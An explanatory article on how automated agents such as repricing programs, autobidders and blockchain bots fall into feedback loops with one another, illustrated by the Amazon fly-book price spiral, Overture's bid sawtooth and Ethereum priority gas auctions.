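# How an automated agent can recognize that it is locked in a feedback loop with another automated system

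## What it means for two automated systems to be locked in a feedback loop

In a feedback loop, one system's output changes another system's behavior, which in turn changes the first system's input. Software now sets prices, places bids, trades shares, routes requests and answers messages, often with somebody else's software on the other side, so these loops form without anyone planning them. Many are harmless, but some drive prices or traffic far beyond what either owner wanted, even though each program does exactly what its owner told it to do.

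In an invented example, two online shops sell the same desk lamp. Shop A delivers faster, so its owner has a pricing program charge 20 percent more than shop B. Shop B's owner wants the lower price and has a program charge 5 percent less than A. Each program updates once a day. If B starts at $20, A moves to $24, B follows to $22.80, and A goes to $27.36. After a month, B is asking more than $1,000, a price at which nobody will buy the lamp. Neither program has a bug, and either rule would have worked well if the other shop's prices had stayed fixed.

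### Loop gain, delay and cycles

Two automated systems are locked in a feedback loop when they are coupled, meaning that each reacts to the other rather than to something else. Each system is the other's counterpart. Control engineering, the discipline that designs thermostats and cruise control, bases its definition of feedback on the same idea. FBSwiki's *Introduction*, a chapter summary for Karl Johan Åström and Richard Murray's textbook on the subject, defines feedback as the interaction of two or more systems that each influence the other, so that their behavior over time is "strongly coupled". The loop is closed while the systems influence each other and open once something interrupts that influence in either direction.

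If A sets its lamp price x to a times B's price y, and B sets y to b times x, then one trip round the loop turns x into abx, and n trips turn it into (ab)ⁿx. The product ab is the loop gain, the factor by which a change is multiplied after one full round. For the lamps it is 1.2 × 0.95 = 1.14, so prices grow by 14 percent a day. Any loop gain above 1 produces this kind of unlimited growth, called a runaway. If the gain is exactly 1, as when A charges 25 percent more than B and B charges 20 percent less than A, prices stay where they are, and an accidental jump is never undone. If the gain is below 1, prices shrink. For example, if B undercuts A by 20 percent while A keeps its 20 percent premium, the gain is 0.96 and both prices fall toward zero, or to a floor if the owners have set one.

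Most pricing rules also include an amount that does not depend on the counterpart, such as a cost. Suppose A charges $12 plus half of B's price, and B charges $6 plus 80 percent of A's. Both rules hold at only one pair of prices, $25 for A and $26 for B, and each round now multiplies the distance from that pair by the loop gain of 0.4. If a typing error puts A's price $10 too high, the error shrinks to $4 after one round and $1.60 after two. This is damping feedback, in which each round makes a disturbance smaller, whereas amplifying feedback makes it larger. The small-gain theorem, which George Zames proved in 1966, extends the rule to a much wider class of systems. If two systems are each stable alone, and the largest factors by which they can magnify a signal multiply to less than 1, then the loop they form is also stable. A loop that fails this condition may still settle.

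Delay, the time an action takes to come back as a change in the input, matters as well as size, and it can turn a correction into a disturbance. For example, a warehouse program might compare stock with a target once a day, order whatever is missing and send back any excess, while a supplier's program carries out each request overnight. If the count is current, one correction removes a shortage of ten boxes. If the count is a day old, the program reads Monday's shortage on Tuesday and orders ten boxes. On Wednesday the stock is right, but the program reads Tuesday's count, which was still ten short, and orders ten more. The stock follows a cycle, a repeating rise and fall that neither settles nor grows without limit: ten boxes short for two days, level for one, ten over for two, level for one, then ten short again, for as long as both programs run.

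### Why the loop is hard to see from inside

Shop B's program has its own factor, 0.95, which looks like modest undercutting. It cannot calculate the loop gain because it does not have A's factor, 1.2. It records only that a competitor's price is rising 14 percent a day, which could equally be the effect of its own prices or of a shortage of lamps.

Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, describe this difficulty precisely for large computer systems. They study metastable failures, which sustain themselves after the shock that started them has gone. The best-known case is a server overloaded by repeated requests. They assign each component a number that measures its distance from a good state. For a server, this might be the number of requests in its queue beyond what it can handle in one step. Only the environment, meaning everything outside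 the component, can raise this number. Each component is guaranteed to return to zero and stay there as long as its environment behaves well.

When engineers connect two such components, each becomes part of the other's environment, and each one's guarantee comes to depend on the other's. After a shock, neither component is in a good state. Each takes steps to restore itself, but those steps may raise the other's number or keep it from falling, and each depends on the other behaving well. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call a closed circle of such steps a metastable fault, and they prove that, in their model, no metastable failure occurs without one. A fault does not always become a failure, because the same components can also help each other recover. The outcome depends on the order in which the helpful and harmful steps take effect.

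Strictly, the lamp shops fall outside this definition, because Farahbakhsh and colleagues exclude pairs of systems that could never settle together. A's price cannot be 20 percent above B's while B's is 5 percent below A's, so no pair of prices satisfies both rules. Anyone who compared the two pricing rules would notice the problem. Farahbakhsh and colleagues are concerned with cases that are harder to notice, because the parts are compatible and each looks right on inspection.

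Their main new case comes from a gaming platform with hundreds of millions of users. A program called the cluster manager keeps a minimum number of worker machines active. Active workers send it a regular signal called a heartbeat. If a heartbeat doesn't arrive in time, the manager treats the worker as crashed, puts it to sleep and wakes an idle one. When a shock crashed some of the workers, the load on the rest rose. Overloaded workers miss heartbeats, so the manager put them to sleep as well and called for replacements. Putting a worker to sleep is almost instant, but waking one is slow because it can involve setting up a virtual machine. Until the replacements came up, even fewer workers carried the load, and the replacements were then overloaded too. The number of active workers rose and fell indefinitely, even after the crashed machines had recovered. Lost messages and queueing delays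 were not involved, and the cause was not apparent in the code of the manager or the workers.

The cluster manager's own sleep commands were causing the missing heartbeats, but it treated each one as a sign of a broken machine, an outside event that called for a response. Farahbakhsh and colleagues designed a replacement that holds back each sleep command until the pending wake-ups have taken effect. They proved that it settles, under the simplifying assumption that overload ends as soon as enough workers are active. Changing the order of actions was enough; the design does not diagnose the loop or use the fact that overloaded workers miss heartbeats.

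Two systems can also be coupled through something that nobody regarded as a channel. In an older incident that Farahbakhsh and colleagues retell, an air conditioner failed and a machine overheated. A thermal manager put the machine to sleep, a load balancer treated the sleeping machine as idle and gave it more work, and the extra work kept it hot. The two programs were linked through the machine's temperature, which designers rarely model. An agent that monitors only its message log would miss a loop like this.

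### Three situations that look alike

Suppose both lamp prices rise for a week. The two programs could be reacting to each other in a loop, or the increases could have a common cause, such as a jump in the price of copper that both programs pass on to customers without reacting to each other. A's program could also be repeating itself, for instance by adding a markup every night to a price that already contains it, while B follows its own costs. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) notes that even a single simple agent can get stuck in a loop under certain conditions in its environment.

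These situations differ in what would happen if one party behaved differently. In a loop, if A froze its price, B would change its price once more and then stop. With a common cause, B's price would keep rising with copper. If A's program is reacting to its own output, removing shop B from the market would not affect A's climb. The price history alone may not show which of these is happening, so the methods for telling a loop from a common cause rely on more than two prices rising together. Missing a real loop and seeing one that isn't there are both expensive mistakes. A false alarm, meaning a judgment that a loop exists when the interaction is harmless or has another cause, might lead A to freeze its price while copper climbs, and to sell at a loss.

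Real markets can combine a common cause with a feedback loop. Many agents may buy or sell at the same moment because they follow similar strategies and read the same signal, and Hammond and colleagues expect this to get worse if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly different agents. A common cause can then start a loop. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework that the Gradient Institute prepared for Australia's industry department, describes how this might happen in insurance or retail energy. One seller cuts its price slightly, and a large population of shopping agents responds to this shared signal by switching to it at once. The seller responds to the surge by raising its price, the agents all switch to the next cheapest provider, that provider raises its price too, and the agents move on again.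 Their own switching is now producing the signal they act on. The framework discusses both stages, but its glossary describes only the synchronized surge. The distinction matters for an agent inside such a crowd because one shopper that stays put can't slow the rest, whereas either lamp shop could end its loop alone.

### Where the problem sits among the risks of AI agents

Hammond and colleagues, writing for the Cooperative AI Foundation, sort the failures of groups of AI agents by what the agents are after. Agents with the same goal can fail to coordinate, agents with different goals can come into conflict, and agents that ought to compete can collude. Separately they list seven risk factors that can lead to any of these:

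- information asymmetries
- network effects
- selection pressures
- destabilising dynamics
- commitment and trust
- emergent agency
- multi-agent security

Hammond and colleagues place feedback loops under destabilising dynamics, one of their risk factors. Treating loops as a risk factor seems right, because they regard these factors as largely independent of the agents' incentives, and loops fit that description. The lamp shops are rivals, while the cluster manager and its workers belong to one company and serve one purpose, yet both pairs produce results nobody wanted.

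The same heading also covers cyclic behavior, chaos, phase transitions and distributional shift. In chaos, tiny differences at the start lead to wholly different outcomes. In a phase transition, a small outside change abruptly tips the whole system into a new kind of behavior. In distributional shift, an agent meets conditions unlike those of its training. Hammond and colleagues point out that other agents are a key source of such shifts, yet methods designed for a single agent often ignore them or at best treat them as an outside influence. An agent trained that way learns to make the same mistake as the cluster manager.

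They also distinguish agents that learn from agents that follow fixed rules. With fixed rules, only the actions and the state of the environment change over time, as with the lamp shops, where a and b are constants. When agents learn, their rules change too, so the loop gain can change while the loop is running. Learning can also create a cycle. Q-learning, a standard method in which a program estimates from experience how good each action is, reliably finds the best policy for a single agent under modest conditions, but several agents using it against one another, with partly conflicting goals, may cycle forever. Much of this evidence comes from small, abstract games, and as of February 2025 Hammond and colleagues knew of no case of chaotic dynamics in the most advanced AI systems.

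Reid and colleagues also consider who can intervene, using a framework with three tiers. Under singular governance, one organization runs every agent, as on the gaming platform, and can rewrite both halves of a loop. Under federated governance, several organizations bring their agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, such as an online marketplace. Open environments have no central authority, and an agent may know nothing reliable about its counterpart. Destabilising dynamics first appear in the federated tier. One condition behind them is what Reid and colleagues call substrate coupling, in which agents affect one another through a shared environment, or because one agent's output becomes another's input, even if none of them models the others. The consultations behind the framework suggest that such encounters were still uncommon among businesses in mid-2026, when companies mostly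 used AI agents for internal work or in narrow customer-facing roles and rarely connected agents to one another by design.

For destabilising dynamics in the federated tier, the framework suggests compulsory delays between a decision and the resulting transaction, and market-wide monitoring that can trigger pauses. It assigns both to whoever runs the shared environment, because no single agent sees the whole system. An open environment has no such operator, so a deploying organization can only set a hard limit on how fast its own agent may act and how much it may consume. This limit caps the damage whether or not the agent has recognized a loop, though Reid and colleagues admit that choosing the threshold is "non-trivial".

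## Two repricing programs and a $23.7 million book

In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon, profnath and bordeebook, were each asking more than a million dollars for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. Both used repricing programs, which update a seller's prices automatically when other sellers' prices change, and the two programs were reacting to each other much as the lamp shops' programs did. Almost everything known about the case comes from *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) by Michael Eisen, an evolutionary biologist at Berkeley who worked out both pricing rules from the prices on the public page.

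### The climb and the collapse

A researcher in Eisen's lab wanted an extra copy of the book, which was out of print. Amazon listed 15 used copies, starting at $35.54, and two new ones. Profnath's new copy cost $1,730,045.91, and Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* lists bordeebook's at $2,198,177.95. The next day both cost nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day bordeebook's price had risen further, to $3,536,675.57.

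Eisen noticed that bordeebook's new price was 1.270589 times profnath's, the same ratio as the day before, and kept watching until the pattern was clear. Once a day, profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Several hours later, bordeebook's program raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

The two factors multiply to a loop gain of 1.2684, so both prices rose by about 27 percent a day and doubled about every 2.9 days. From bordeebook's starting price of $2,198,177.95, one round gives $2.79 million and two give $3.54 million, as Eisen observed. Ten rounds multiply the starting price by 10.78, which gives the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. CNN's *A Flash Crash On Amazon?* (2011) dates Eisen's observations from 8 to 18 April, so the programs completed one round every day.

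On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23. Bordeebook's program was still following its rule, so its price fell from $23.7 million to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's. Eisen concluded that somebody had finally noticed. Neither the sellers nor Amazon responded to CNN, so nobody else knows who stepped in or why.

Whoever changed the price left the loop gain alone, and within days the price was climbing again. Kent Anderson, in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, found it at $237.19 on 23 April, and CNN found the new copy at $976.98 two days later. At the earlier rate of 27 percent a day, a fourfold rise takes about six days, so at least one program must have been updating more often or using a different rule, unless a person was changing prices by hand. By 26 April profnath had withdrawn, according to The Register's *Amazon algorithms price bio book at over $23m*. That same day AskWoody,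 a technology newsletter, found only one new copy listed, bordeebook's, still at $976.98. We would expect a price driven by a loop to stop moving once the other seller had gone, though one day without a change is weak evidence of a loop.

Nobody recorded how the first climb began. If it started near the prices of 19 April and kept the same pace, it lasted 51 days, and the programs had been raising prices for nearly six weeks before anyone in Eisen's lab looked at the page.

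### Why each rule made sense alone

Eisen's explanation for profnath's rule is that the seller had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than every rival, for example by asking $9.98 when a rival asks $10.00. If the other sellers don't react, such a program changes its price once and stops.

Bordeebook's reason for charging more than a seller listed on the same page is less clear. It may have been relying on its reputation. The Register counted more than 128,000 customer ratings for bordeebook and about 8,000 for profnath, and some buyers may pay extra for a seller with a long record. The rare-book dealer Dan Gregory (2011), in *The Genetics of Book Price Design*, describes overpricing as a common shortcut among sellers who know little about books. If another seller asks $50, a price of $55 suggests a better copy or a better class of bookseller.

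Eisen preferred another guess, that bordeebook did not have the book. He supposed it had copied a listing and would buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so its price had to exceed profnath's by enough to cover the purchase and leave a profit. Some companies do work this way, and Book Riot describes ones that list books they don't own at 20 percent above an existing offer. Bordeebook's listing outlasted profnath's, which is slight evidence against the guess, although a program might leave up an offer that its owner could no longer fulfill.

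If Eisen is right, profnath's price was bordeebook's cost. Adding a fixed markup to cost is one of the oldest rules in retail, and the price should rise when the cost does. The rule fails only if the supplier's price depends on the seller's own price, and it includes no check for that.

A much smaller markup would also have produced a runaway, because any markup above about 0.17 percent more than offsets a rival's 0.17 percent undercut. With a markup of 5 percent, the loop gain would have been 1.048 and prices would have doubled about every 15 days. A seller who checked the listing occasionally could much more easily have mistaken this slower climb for a healthy market.

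### What each program had to go on

Each program had access to its own past prices, the other seller's posted prices and, presumably, its owner's sales. Sales were the least informative, at least early on, because a specialist book can go weeks without selling even at a fair price. The price histories were much more informative. Either program's own prices would have shown the same percentage rise every day, a pattern that changes in costs or demand would be very unlikely to produce.

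Comparing the two price histories would have revealed more, including the multiplier that the other program was using. If bordeebook's program had divided each new profnath price by the price bordeebook had been asking just before, it would have gotten 0.9983 every time. Multiplying that by its own 1.270589 gives the loop gain. Eisen made an equivalent comparison from outside and remarked that one could predict the sellers' prices to the fifth significant digit. Such an exact ratio makes it unlikely that a common cause was moving both prices, and the program could have tested that remaining possibility by holding its own price still for a day.

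Victor Rosenman, the head of the repricing company Feedvisor, told CNN that repricing algorithms already try to detect whether they are competing with computers or people and adjust their strategy accordingly. CNN does not report how they do this. Timing is one likely clue. The Sling's *How Algorithms on Amazon “Look to Raise Prices 24/7”* gives the example of a seller whose price changes every 15 minutes. But a competing program may be following somebody else's prices, so detecting it does not show that the two programs are reacting to each other.

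Much cruder checks would also have stopped the rise. Suppose the climb began on 19 April, when bordeebook's price was $134.97, and the cheapest used copy stayed at $35.54. Suppose also that bordeebook's program had one extra rule.

| Extra rule in bordeebook's program | Day it takes effect | bordeebook's price by then |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after three equal percentage rises | 3 | $275 |
| Never ask more than ten times the cheapest used copy | 5 | $355 |
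| Never ask more than $1,000 | 9 | $1,000 |

The $1,000 ceiling is the simplest, and it works even if neither program recognizes the loop. Once bordeebook's price reaches the limit, it no longer depends on profnath's, which breaks the loop. Profnath's price then settles at $998.30. A ceiling in profnath's program would have worked as well. Even a badly chosen ceiling helps, since a $10,000 limit would have taken effect only ten days later than a $1,000 one. Rosenman told CNN that leaving out ceilings and floors was "a very basic mistake". Rosenman had a service to sell, but the arithmetic supports the claim. A ceiling cannot bring the price back to a sensible level, however. Both sellers would still have listed the book near $1,000, while other shops sold used copies for $35.

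The prices of used copies are a reference from outside the loop. They also help to rule out a common cause, because a surge of interest in fly genetics should have made used copies expensive too. This comparison fails if the used-book sellers have programs that follow the prices of new copies.

Stopping after three equal rises is the only one of these rules that responds to the loop itself, and it acts soonest. It can raise a false alarm, though, because a rival may be raising its price by a fixed percentage on a schedule. A high price is a poor signal by itself, because some Amazon merchants mark books up enormously as a strategy, as David Streitfeld describes in *Amazon’s Curious Case of the $2,630.52 Used Paperback*.

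Minimum and maximum prices are now standard in repricing tools. Walmart's tool for sellers has both for each item, as *Repricing during item setup* explains. According to Amazon's *Automate pricing*, sellers using Amazon's free tool must set a minimum price and may set a maximum. If they set no maximum, the tool keeps their offers from going significantly above recent prices, which Amazon's *What is Automate Pricing?* describes as prices on or off Amazon. This limit would catch a jump of 27 percent a day more easily than a slow spiral, because recent prices also rise during a slow spiral. Prices from outside Amazon protect better against a slow spiral, provided that those shops are not following Amazon's prices.

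Amazon also notifies sellers of suspected pricing errors and, in serious cases, may deactivate the listing. In the seller forum thread *Potential High Pricing Error*, Seller_kCQyfTeKnf6eX asked why Amazon had deactivated a book priced at $10.95 when about six other sellers were asking $11 to $12. A bookseller with a very large catalog replied that it had given up trying to fix the thousands of listings Amazon had disabled this way. Two complaints don't show how often the limit misfires, but they do show that a false alarm can remove a reasonable offer and that the seller may not find it worth the work to restore it.

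### Downward spirals

When both programs undercut, prices fall. Two copies of profnath's program would have had a loop gain of 0.9966, which halves the price about every 204 rounds. Many sellers instead undercut by a fixed amount, usually a penny. Each round then lowers the price by two cents, whatever its level, until one program reaches its floor. Gregory writes that most used-book prices fall this way, often to a single penny, and that the high-volume sellers make their profit on the shipping charge.

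This is much more ordinary than a million-dollar book. In the sales data behind *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion*, firms that started using repricing tools lowered their prices by 16.93 percent, and market prices fell by 9.67 percent. Shoppers gain from that, so a falling price alone doesn't show that something is wrong. It is a problem for sellers, though, and repricing companies have responded with "resetting" strategies, which regularly raise the price to try to get competitors to follow. An undercutting program does follow, because its price is tied to its rival's, and then the two programs start lowering their prices again, which creates a cycle. In markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting strategy eventually raised market prices by 11.4 percent, although such cycles were still fairly rare in the data.

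Programs that match a rival's price without undercutting it can get stuck at a low price. According to GeekWire's summary of a Wall Street Journal report based on accounts from former Amazon employees, when a retailer such as Target held a sale, Amazon's program matched the discount and other retailers matched it too. Because the loop gain was exactly 1, Amazon and the others kept matching each other at the low price after Target's sale ended.

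Amazon says it tried a pricing system called Project Nessie for a few years to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low. In its complaint against Amazon, the FTC (2023), a US competition regulator, alleges that Nessie's sole purpose was to raise prices by manipulating other shops' pricing programs into matching Amazon's increases. It also alleges that, by Amazon's own calculations, Nessie brought in more than $1 billion in extra profit from 2016 through 2018. The accounts conflict over motive, but in both, Nessie relied on rival programs copying Amazon's price. A company that understands such a loop well enough to reverse a downward spiral can also use it to push prices above where they started.

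Downward failures also do their damage faster, because an absurdly low price attracts buyers at once, while an absurdly high one loses sales. On 12 December 2014, between 7 and 8 pm, sellers using a tool called RepricerExpress found their goods listed on Amazon's UK site for as little as a penny. One video game retailer told Channel 4 News that it had already shipped goods worth £10,990.78 (*Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch*, 2014). Fortune (2014) reports losses of up to $30,000 and one user's complaint that $15,000 worth of stock had gone within 40 minutes. Amazon said it could not cancel orders that had already gone out.

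There is only weak evidence for Fortune's claim that the failure was a self-reinforcing loop. All the affected sellers used the same tool, so a single fault in it could have cut every price without any program reacting to another. The speed of the drop also suggests a single fault, because two programs taking turns to undercut each other by a penny would need about 2,000 price changes within the hour to bring a $20 item down to one cent.

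Price floors should have contained the problem, whatever caused it. Practical Ecommerce's *The end of automated Amazon repricing?* explains that the tool was meant never to go below the minimum price each seller had set, but somehow went below it. The floor was part of the same software that set the prices, so one fault could disable both. A limit enforced separately by the marketplace would not have failed with the software.

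## Bidding wars between programs in search advertising and on Ethereum

A marketplace that sells by auction decides who pays, how much, and whether bidders can see one another's bids, and these rules affect whether the bidders' programs get caught in a loop. Researchers have closely measured two such loops, one in the early auctions for search advertisements and one among trading bots on the Ethereum blockchain. In both, winning was worth a limited amount, which gave bidders a reason to stop that the two booksellers' programs lacked. Their bids could not grow forever, and instead climbed and collapsed in a cycle or used up the value of the prize.

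### The sawtooth at Overture

Overture, which Yahoo bought in 2003, sold the ads that appear with search results. Advertisers bid on a keyword, the highest bidder's ad appeared first, and each advertiser paid its own bid for each click. Some left the bidding to a program. An advertiser gave Overture's "autobidder" the most it would pay per click, and the program raised the bid a cent at a time to get the highest position within that limit. It also cut bids that were higher than necessary for their position. If the top advertiser was bidding $0.80 and the next one $0.60, it lowered the top bid to $0.61.

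Edelman and Ostrovsky's *Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (2007) shows what happens when two advertisers both bid this way. A click is worth $0.60 to one and $0.80 to the other, the minimum bid is $0.05, and bids rise one cent at a time. Suppose the two advertisers are a florist and a gift shop.

| Move | Florist's bid | Gift shop's bid | First place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $0.05 | $0.06 | Gift shop |
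| 1 | $0.07 | $0.06 | Florist |
| 2 | $0.07 | $0.08 | Gift shop |
| 53 | $0.59 | $0.58 | Florist |
| 54 | $0.59 | $0.60 | Gift shop |
| 55 | $0.05 | $0.60 | Gift shop |
| 56 | $0.05 | $0.06 | Gift shop |

Each advertiser pays what it bids, so beating the other by more than a cent wastes money. The climb ends when the florist would have to bid $0.61 for a click worth $0.60. It can't win first place at a profit, and any bid will keep it in second, so it drops to the minimum. The gift shop can now keep first place for $0.06 instead of $0.60, so it lowers its bid too. After 56 moves, both bids are back where they started.

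When the gift shop lowers its bid, the bids start climbing again. The lower bid would save the shop 54 cents a click if the florist stayed at $0.05, but the florist's program responds by retaking first place. Like the repricing programs, the autobidder treats the other bid as fixed.

Yahoo gave Edelman and Ostrovsky every bid in 1,000 of Overture's top keyword markets from June 2002 to June 2003. Over time, the bids form a sawtooth of slow rises and sudden falls. This pattern was present for most keywords most of the time, and in one market it lasted at least a week. The advertiser who valued first place most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two were competing for it.

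It is less clear that Overture lost money, because the case for a loss depends on keywords with many bidders. In the example, the top bid averages about 33 cents over a cycle, whereas an auction in which both advertisers bid their true values and the winner pays the second-highest bid would bring in 60 cents. Edelman and Ostrovsky used real bids to estimate revenue under a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) auction, which charges each advertiser for the value the others lose because it takes part, and so makes bidding one's true value the best strategy. They took an advertiser's highest bid in a week as the value it placed on a click. For the median keyword, a VCG auction would have brought in only 68 percent of Overture's actual revenue. For keywords with at least ten bidders, it would have brought in 7 to 9 percent more on average. Edelman and Ostrovsky consider these crowded markets the relevant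 ones because competition for valuable keywords was increasing, and they note that their estimates of VCG revenue are too low if advertisers never bid their full value.

### Charging the second price

Google and Yahoo later used second-price rules, under which an advertiser pays roughly the next bid below its own. If the florist drops to $0.05, the gift shop's cost per click falls too, even though the gift shop is still bidding $0.80. The gift shop would save nothing by lowering its bid, so it has no reason to follow the florist down. The florist then can't retake first place by adding a cent, so the bids don't start climbing again, and neither program has to recognize the loop.

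Advertisers still have some reason to adjust their bids. An advertiser may prefer a slightly worse position at a much lower price, so bidding below its true value can pay. Edelman and Ostrovsky checked the rankings for ten keywords on both search engines about every seven minutes from 23 March to 4 April 2005. Some markets had become very stable, and Travelocity held first place for "car rent" on Yahoo throughout. Across all ten keywords, however, the median stay in first place was 14 minutes on each search engine, much too short to be explained by changes in what a click was worth. For "mesothelioma" on Yahoo, two websites kept replacing each other every 7 to 21 minutes.

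In Google search ads for "arthritis", one website regained first place within about seven minutes whenever it lost it, while its competitor sometimes took many hours to respond. Edelman and Ostrovsky infer that the first used a fast robot and the second a slow one or a person. They did not have the bids behind these rankings, so they could not rule out a technical cause. They also lacked comparable rankings from before the second-price rules, so their data don't show how much those rules reduced the cycling.

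They also considered letting advertisers change their bids only a few times a day. This would slow the sawtooth without removing its cause, and it would prevent advertisers from responding quickly to real changes in demand. It might also make collusion easier.

### Outbidding each other within seconds on Ethereum

Ethereum is a ledger that many computers maintain together. It also runs small programs, including exchanges where people trade digital tokens. To make a payment or use one of these programs, a person or bot sends the network a transaction. In 2018, computers called miners gathered pending transactions into blocks, adding a block about every 15 seconds on average but at unpredictable moments. The sender paid the miner for the computation the transaction used, which was measured in units called gas, and chose the price per unit. Miners usually put the transactions with the highest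 gas price first, so the gas price worked as a bid for an early place in the block.

An early place is valuable to a bot that has found an arbitrage opportunity, a chance to buy something and immediately sell it for more. On 15 November 2018, somebody offered to buy an obscure token called Free Coin at ten times the market rate, probably because of a typing error. A bot could buy the tokens for 0.14 ether, Ethereum's currency, and sell them to this person for 0.93 ether, a gain of 0.79 ether (about $267). It could put both trades into one transaction, so that either both would complete or neither would. Only the first such transaction could succeed, and everyone could see the pending ones, so bots competed by resubmitting theirs with a higher gas price. Daian, Goldfeder and colleagues (2019) named these contests priority gas auctions in *Flash Boys 2.0*.

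Two bots competed for the Free Coin trade. Both started at about 25 gwei per unit of gas (a gwei is a billionth of an ether). One placed 42 bids in 13.4 seconds and the other 43 in 12.1 seconds, each raising its bid by an average of about 15 percent each time. The miner included the winning bid of 134.02 gwei, placed after 4.9 seconds, and the losing bid of 133.76 gwei. The winner paid a fee of about $5 for a gain of $267. The loser's transaction failed but still used 30 percent as much gas as the winner's, for which the miner charged about $1.50.

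Both bots kept bidding for almost nine seconds after the winning bid, and the last bid was 8,856 gwei. If that bid had won and used as much gas as the winning transaction, the fee would have been 1.00 ether, or $339, which was more than the $267 prize. The bots avoided this loss only because the miner had included bids made much earlier.

### Why losers who pay can bid past the value of the prize

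A bidder that pays only if it wins has no reason to bid more than the prize is worth. This changes if the loser has to pay too. The classic example is Shubik's *The Dollar Auction game* (1971), in which a dollar goes to the highest bidder but the second-highest bidder must also pay their bid. Conversable Economist's *Martin Shubik's Dollar Auction Game* (2011) explains why the players keep bidding. Suppose one player has bid 95 cents and the other a dollar. The first player loses 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents by winning with a bid of $1.05. The other player then faces the same choice, and stopping never looks better to either player than one more raise.

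The same comparison shows how high bids can go when losers pay only part of what they bid. Let V be the value of the prize and c the fraction of its own bid that a loser pays. A trailing bidder with a bid of x loses cx if it stops and gets V − y if it wins by bidding y, so raising looks better as long as y is less than V + cx. If each bid is only slightly above the last, the limit is about V/(1 − c). When losers pay nothing, the limit is V. When they pay 30 percent, as in the Free Coin auction, it is about 1.4 times V, and the final bid of 1.00 ether is within it. When they pay in full, as in the dollar auction, there is no limit. Daian and colleagues use the same stopping rule in their model of a bot that responds to rival bids.

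This reasoning wrongly assumes that the next raise will win. Ødegaard and Zheng (2017), in *Multilateral Deescalation in the Dollar Auction*, analyzed the original game for players who correctly anticipate each other's strategies. They proved, contrary to Shubik's conjecture, that the players' combined payments average at most a dollar in any equilibrium. The total can still exceed a dollar in an individual game, but players who regularly overpay have failed to anticipate how the others will respond. According to Conversable Economist, Shubik recommended playing the game at parties, where people don't start calculating until after at least two bids. A program that compares only "stop now" with "win with the next bid" makes the same mistake every time. It needs to recognize the situation before its first bid, because every raise increases what it will lose by stopping.

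### Were the bots cooperating?

The blockchain keeps only the transactions that miners include, so it holds almost no trace of a bidding war. To see the bids, Daian and colleagues ran six modified network nodes around the world for nine months and recorded more than 708 million observations. Most auctions had two bidders, and a new one began every few hours. The researchers estimated total arbitrage revenue at more than $6 million, counting only trades that left the bot with a gain in every token it touched. The median winner kept 65 percent of the revenue, partly because most opportunities had only one bidder. In contested auctions, many winners made almost nothing, but the average winner still kept more than half of the revenue.

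Daian and colleagues suspected that the bots were cooperating without an agreement. Nobody knew when the next block would arrive and end the auction. If bids rose slowly, it would probably arrive while they were still low, and more of the prize would go to a bot than to the miner. Two bots could therefore both do well by taking turns making the smallest raise allowed, each ready to bid away the whole prize if the other jumped ahead. Daian and colleagues proved that neither bot would gain by breaking this pattern first, given the delays they had measured on Ethereum.

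The data fit the prediction in one respect. The most common network software passed on a replacement transaction only if it raised the gas price by at least 12.5 percent, and over time the bots' typical raises converged on 12.5 and 15 percent. Daian and colleagues claim only that the bots were moving toward cooperation. Even that seems uncertain to us, because a purely competitive bot trying to win at the lowest price would also make the smallest raise. Better evidence would be bots regularly punishing a rival that raised too early, for instance by bidding away the whole prize.

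Some of the bots may not have been reacting to each other. Daian and colleagues observed a strategy called blind raising, in which a bot increases its bid on a fixed schedule, whatever its rival does. If news of a rival's bid takes longer to arrive than the required pause between a bot's own bids, blind raising can beat waiting to be outbid. Two blind raisers' bids would both rise steeply, as in a bidding war, but there would be no feedback loop between them. A bot could test whether its rival is reacting to it by pausing its own bids, since a blind raiser would keep raising.

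### Hiding the bids

Open bidding also burdened Ethereum's other users. Each raise was another message for the network to carry, and failed transactions took up space in blocks. *Frontrunning the MEV Crisis*, the founding statement of Flashbots, whose leaders included Daian, proposed sealed bids instead. A bot would send its transactions and its bid privately through an intermediary called a relay, and miners would choose the most profitable offers. Rivals could not see the bid, so they could not respond to it during the auction. A losing bot's transactions did not go into the block, so it did not pay for a failed attempt.

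Weintraub, Ferreira Torres and colleagues (2022) found in *A Flash(bot) in the Pan* that within eight months, miners using the system had about 99.9 percent of Ethereum's mining power. Powerful miners were making more than twice as much as before, while the share going to everyone else had shrunk. Daian and colleagues' model had pointed to this outcome. If two bots want the same prize and each can make only one hidden bid, each has to offer almost the entire value to have a good chance of winning. Public bidding, in which offers rose slowly, had wasted network capacity but let bots keep more of the prize.

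Ethereum has since replaced miners with validators, who deposit ether as security and propose blocks in fixed 12-second slots. Daian and colleagues had predicted that such a change would favor sealed bids, because bidders who know roughly when an auction will end can wait until the last moment to bid. Most validators now have specialized builders assemble their blocks. As *Boost+* (2026) explains, bots send their transactions with bids to builders, who then compete to have the validator choose their block.

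In *Open vs. Sealed*, Adadurov, Barseghyan and colleagues (2026) examined 2.2 million bot transactions from September 2024 to August 2025, worth a total of $168.5 million. On average, bots paid out 79 percent of the value they captured. The figure was 67 percent for one common kind of arbitrage and 95 percent for sandwich attacks, in which a bot buys just before another trader's large purchase and sells just after it. The median winner in Daian and colleagues' sample paid out only about 35 percent. The two samples cover different trades, and one figure is an average and the other a median, but the theory of sealed bids predicts a difference in this direction.

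The bidding war has partly moved to the builders, who still bid openly against one another. Sealing the bids stops bots from reacting to each other within an auction, but bots that learn from past results can still adapt to each other from one auction to the next. Adadurov and colleagues cite an experiment on Polygon, another blockchain with sealed bids, in which a program that learned from past auctions captured 49 percent of the available profit against existing bots.

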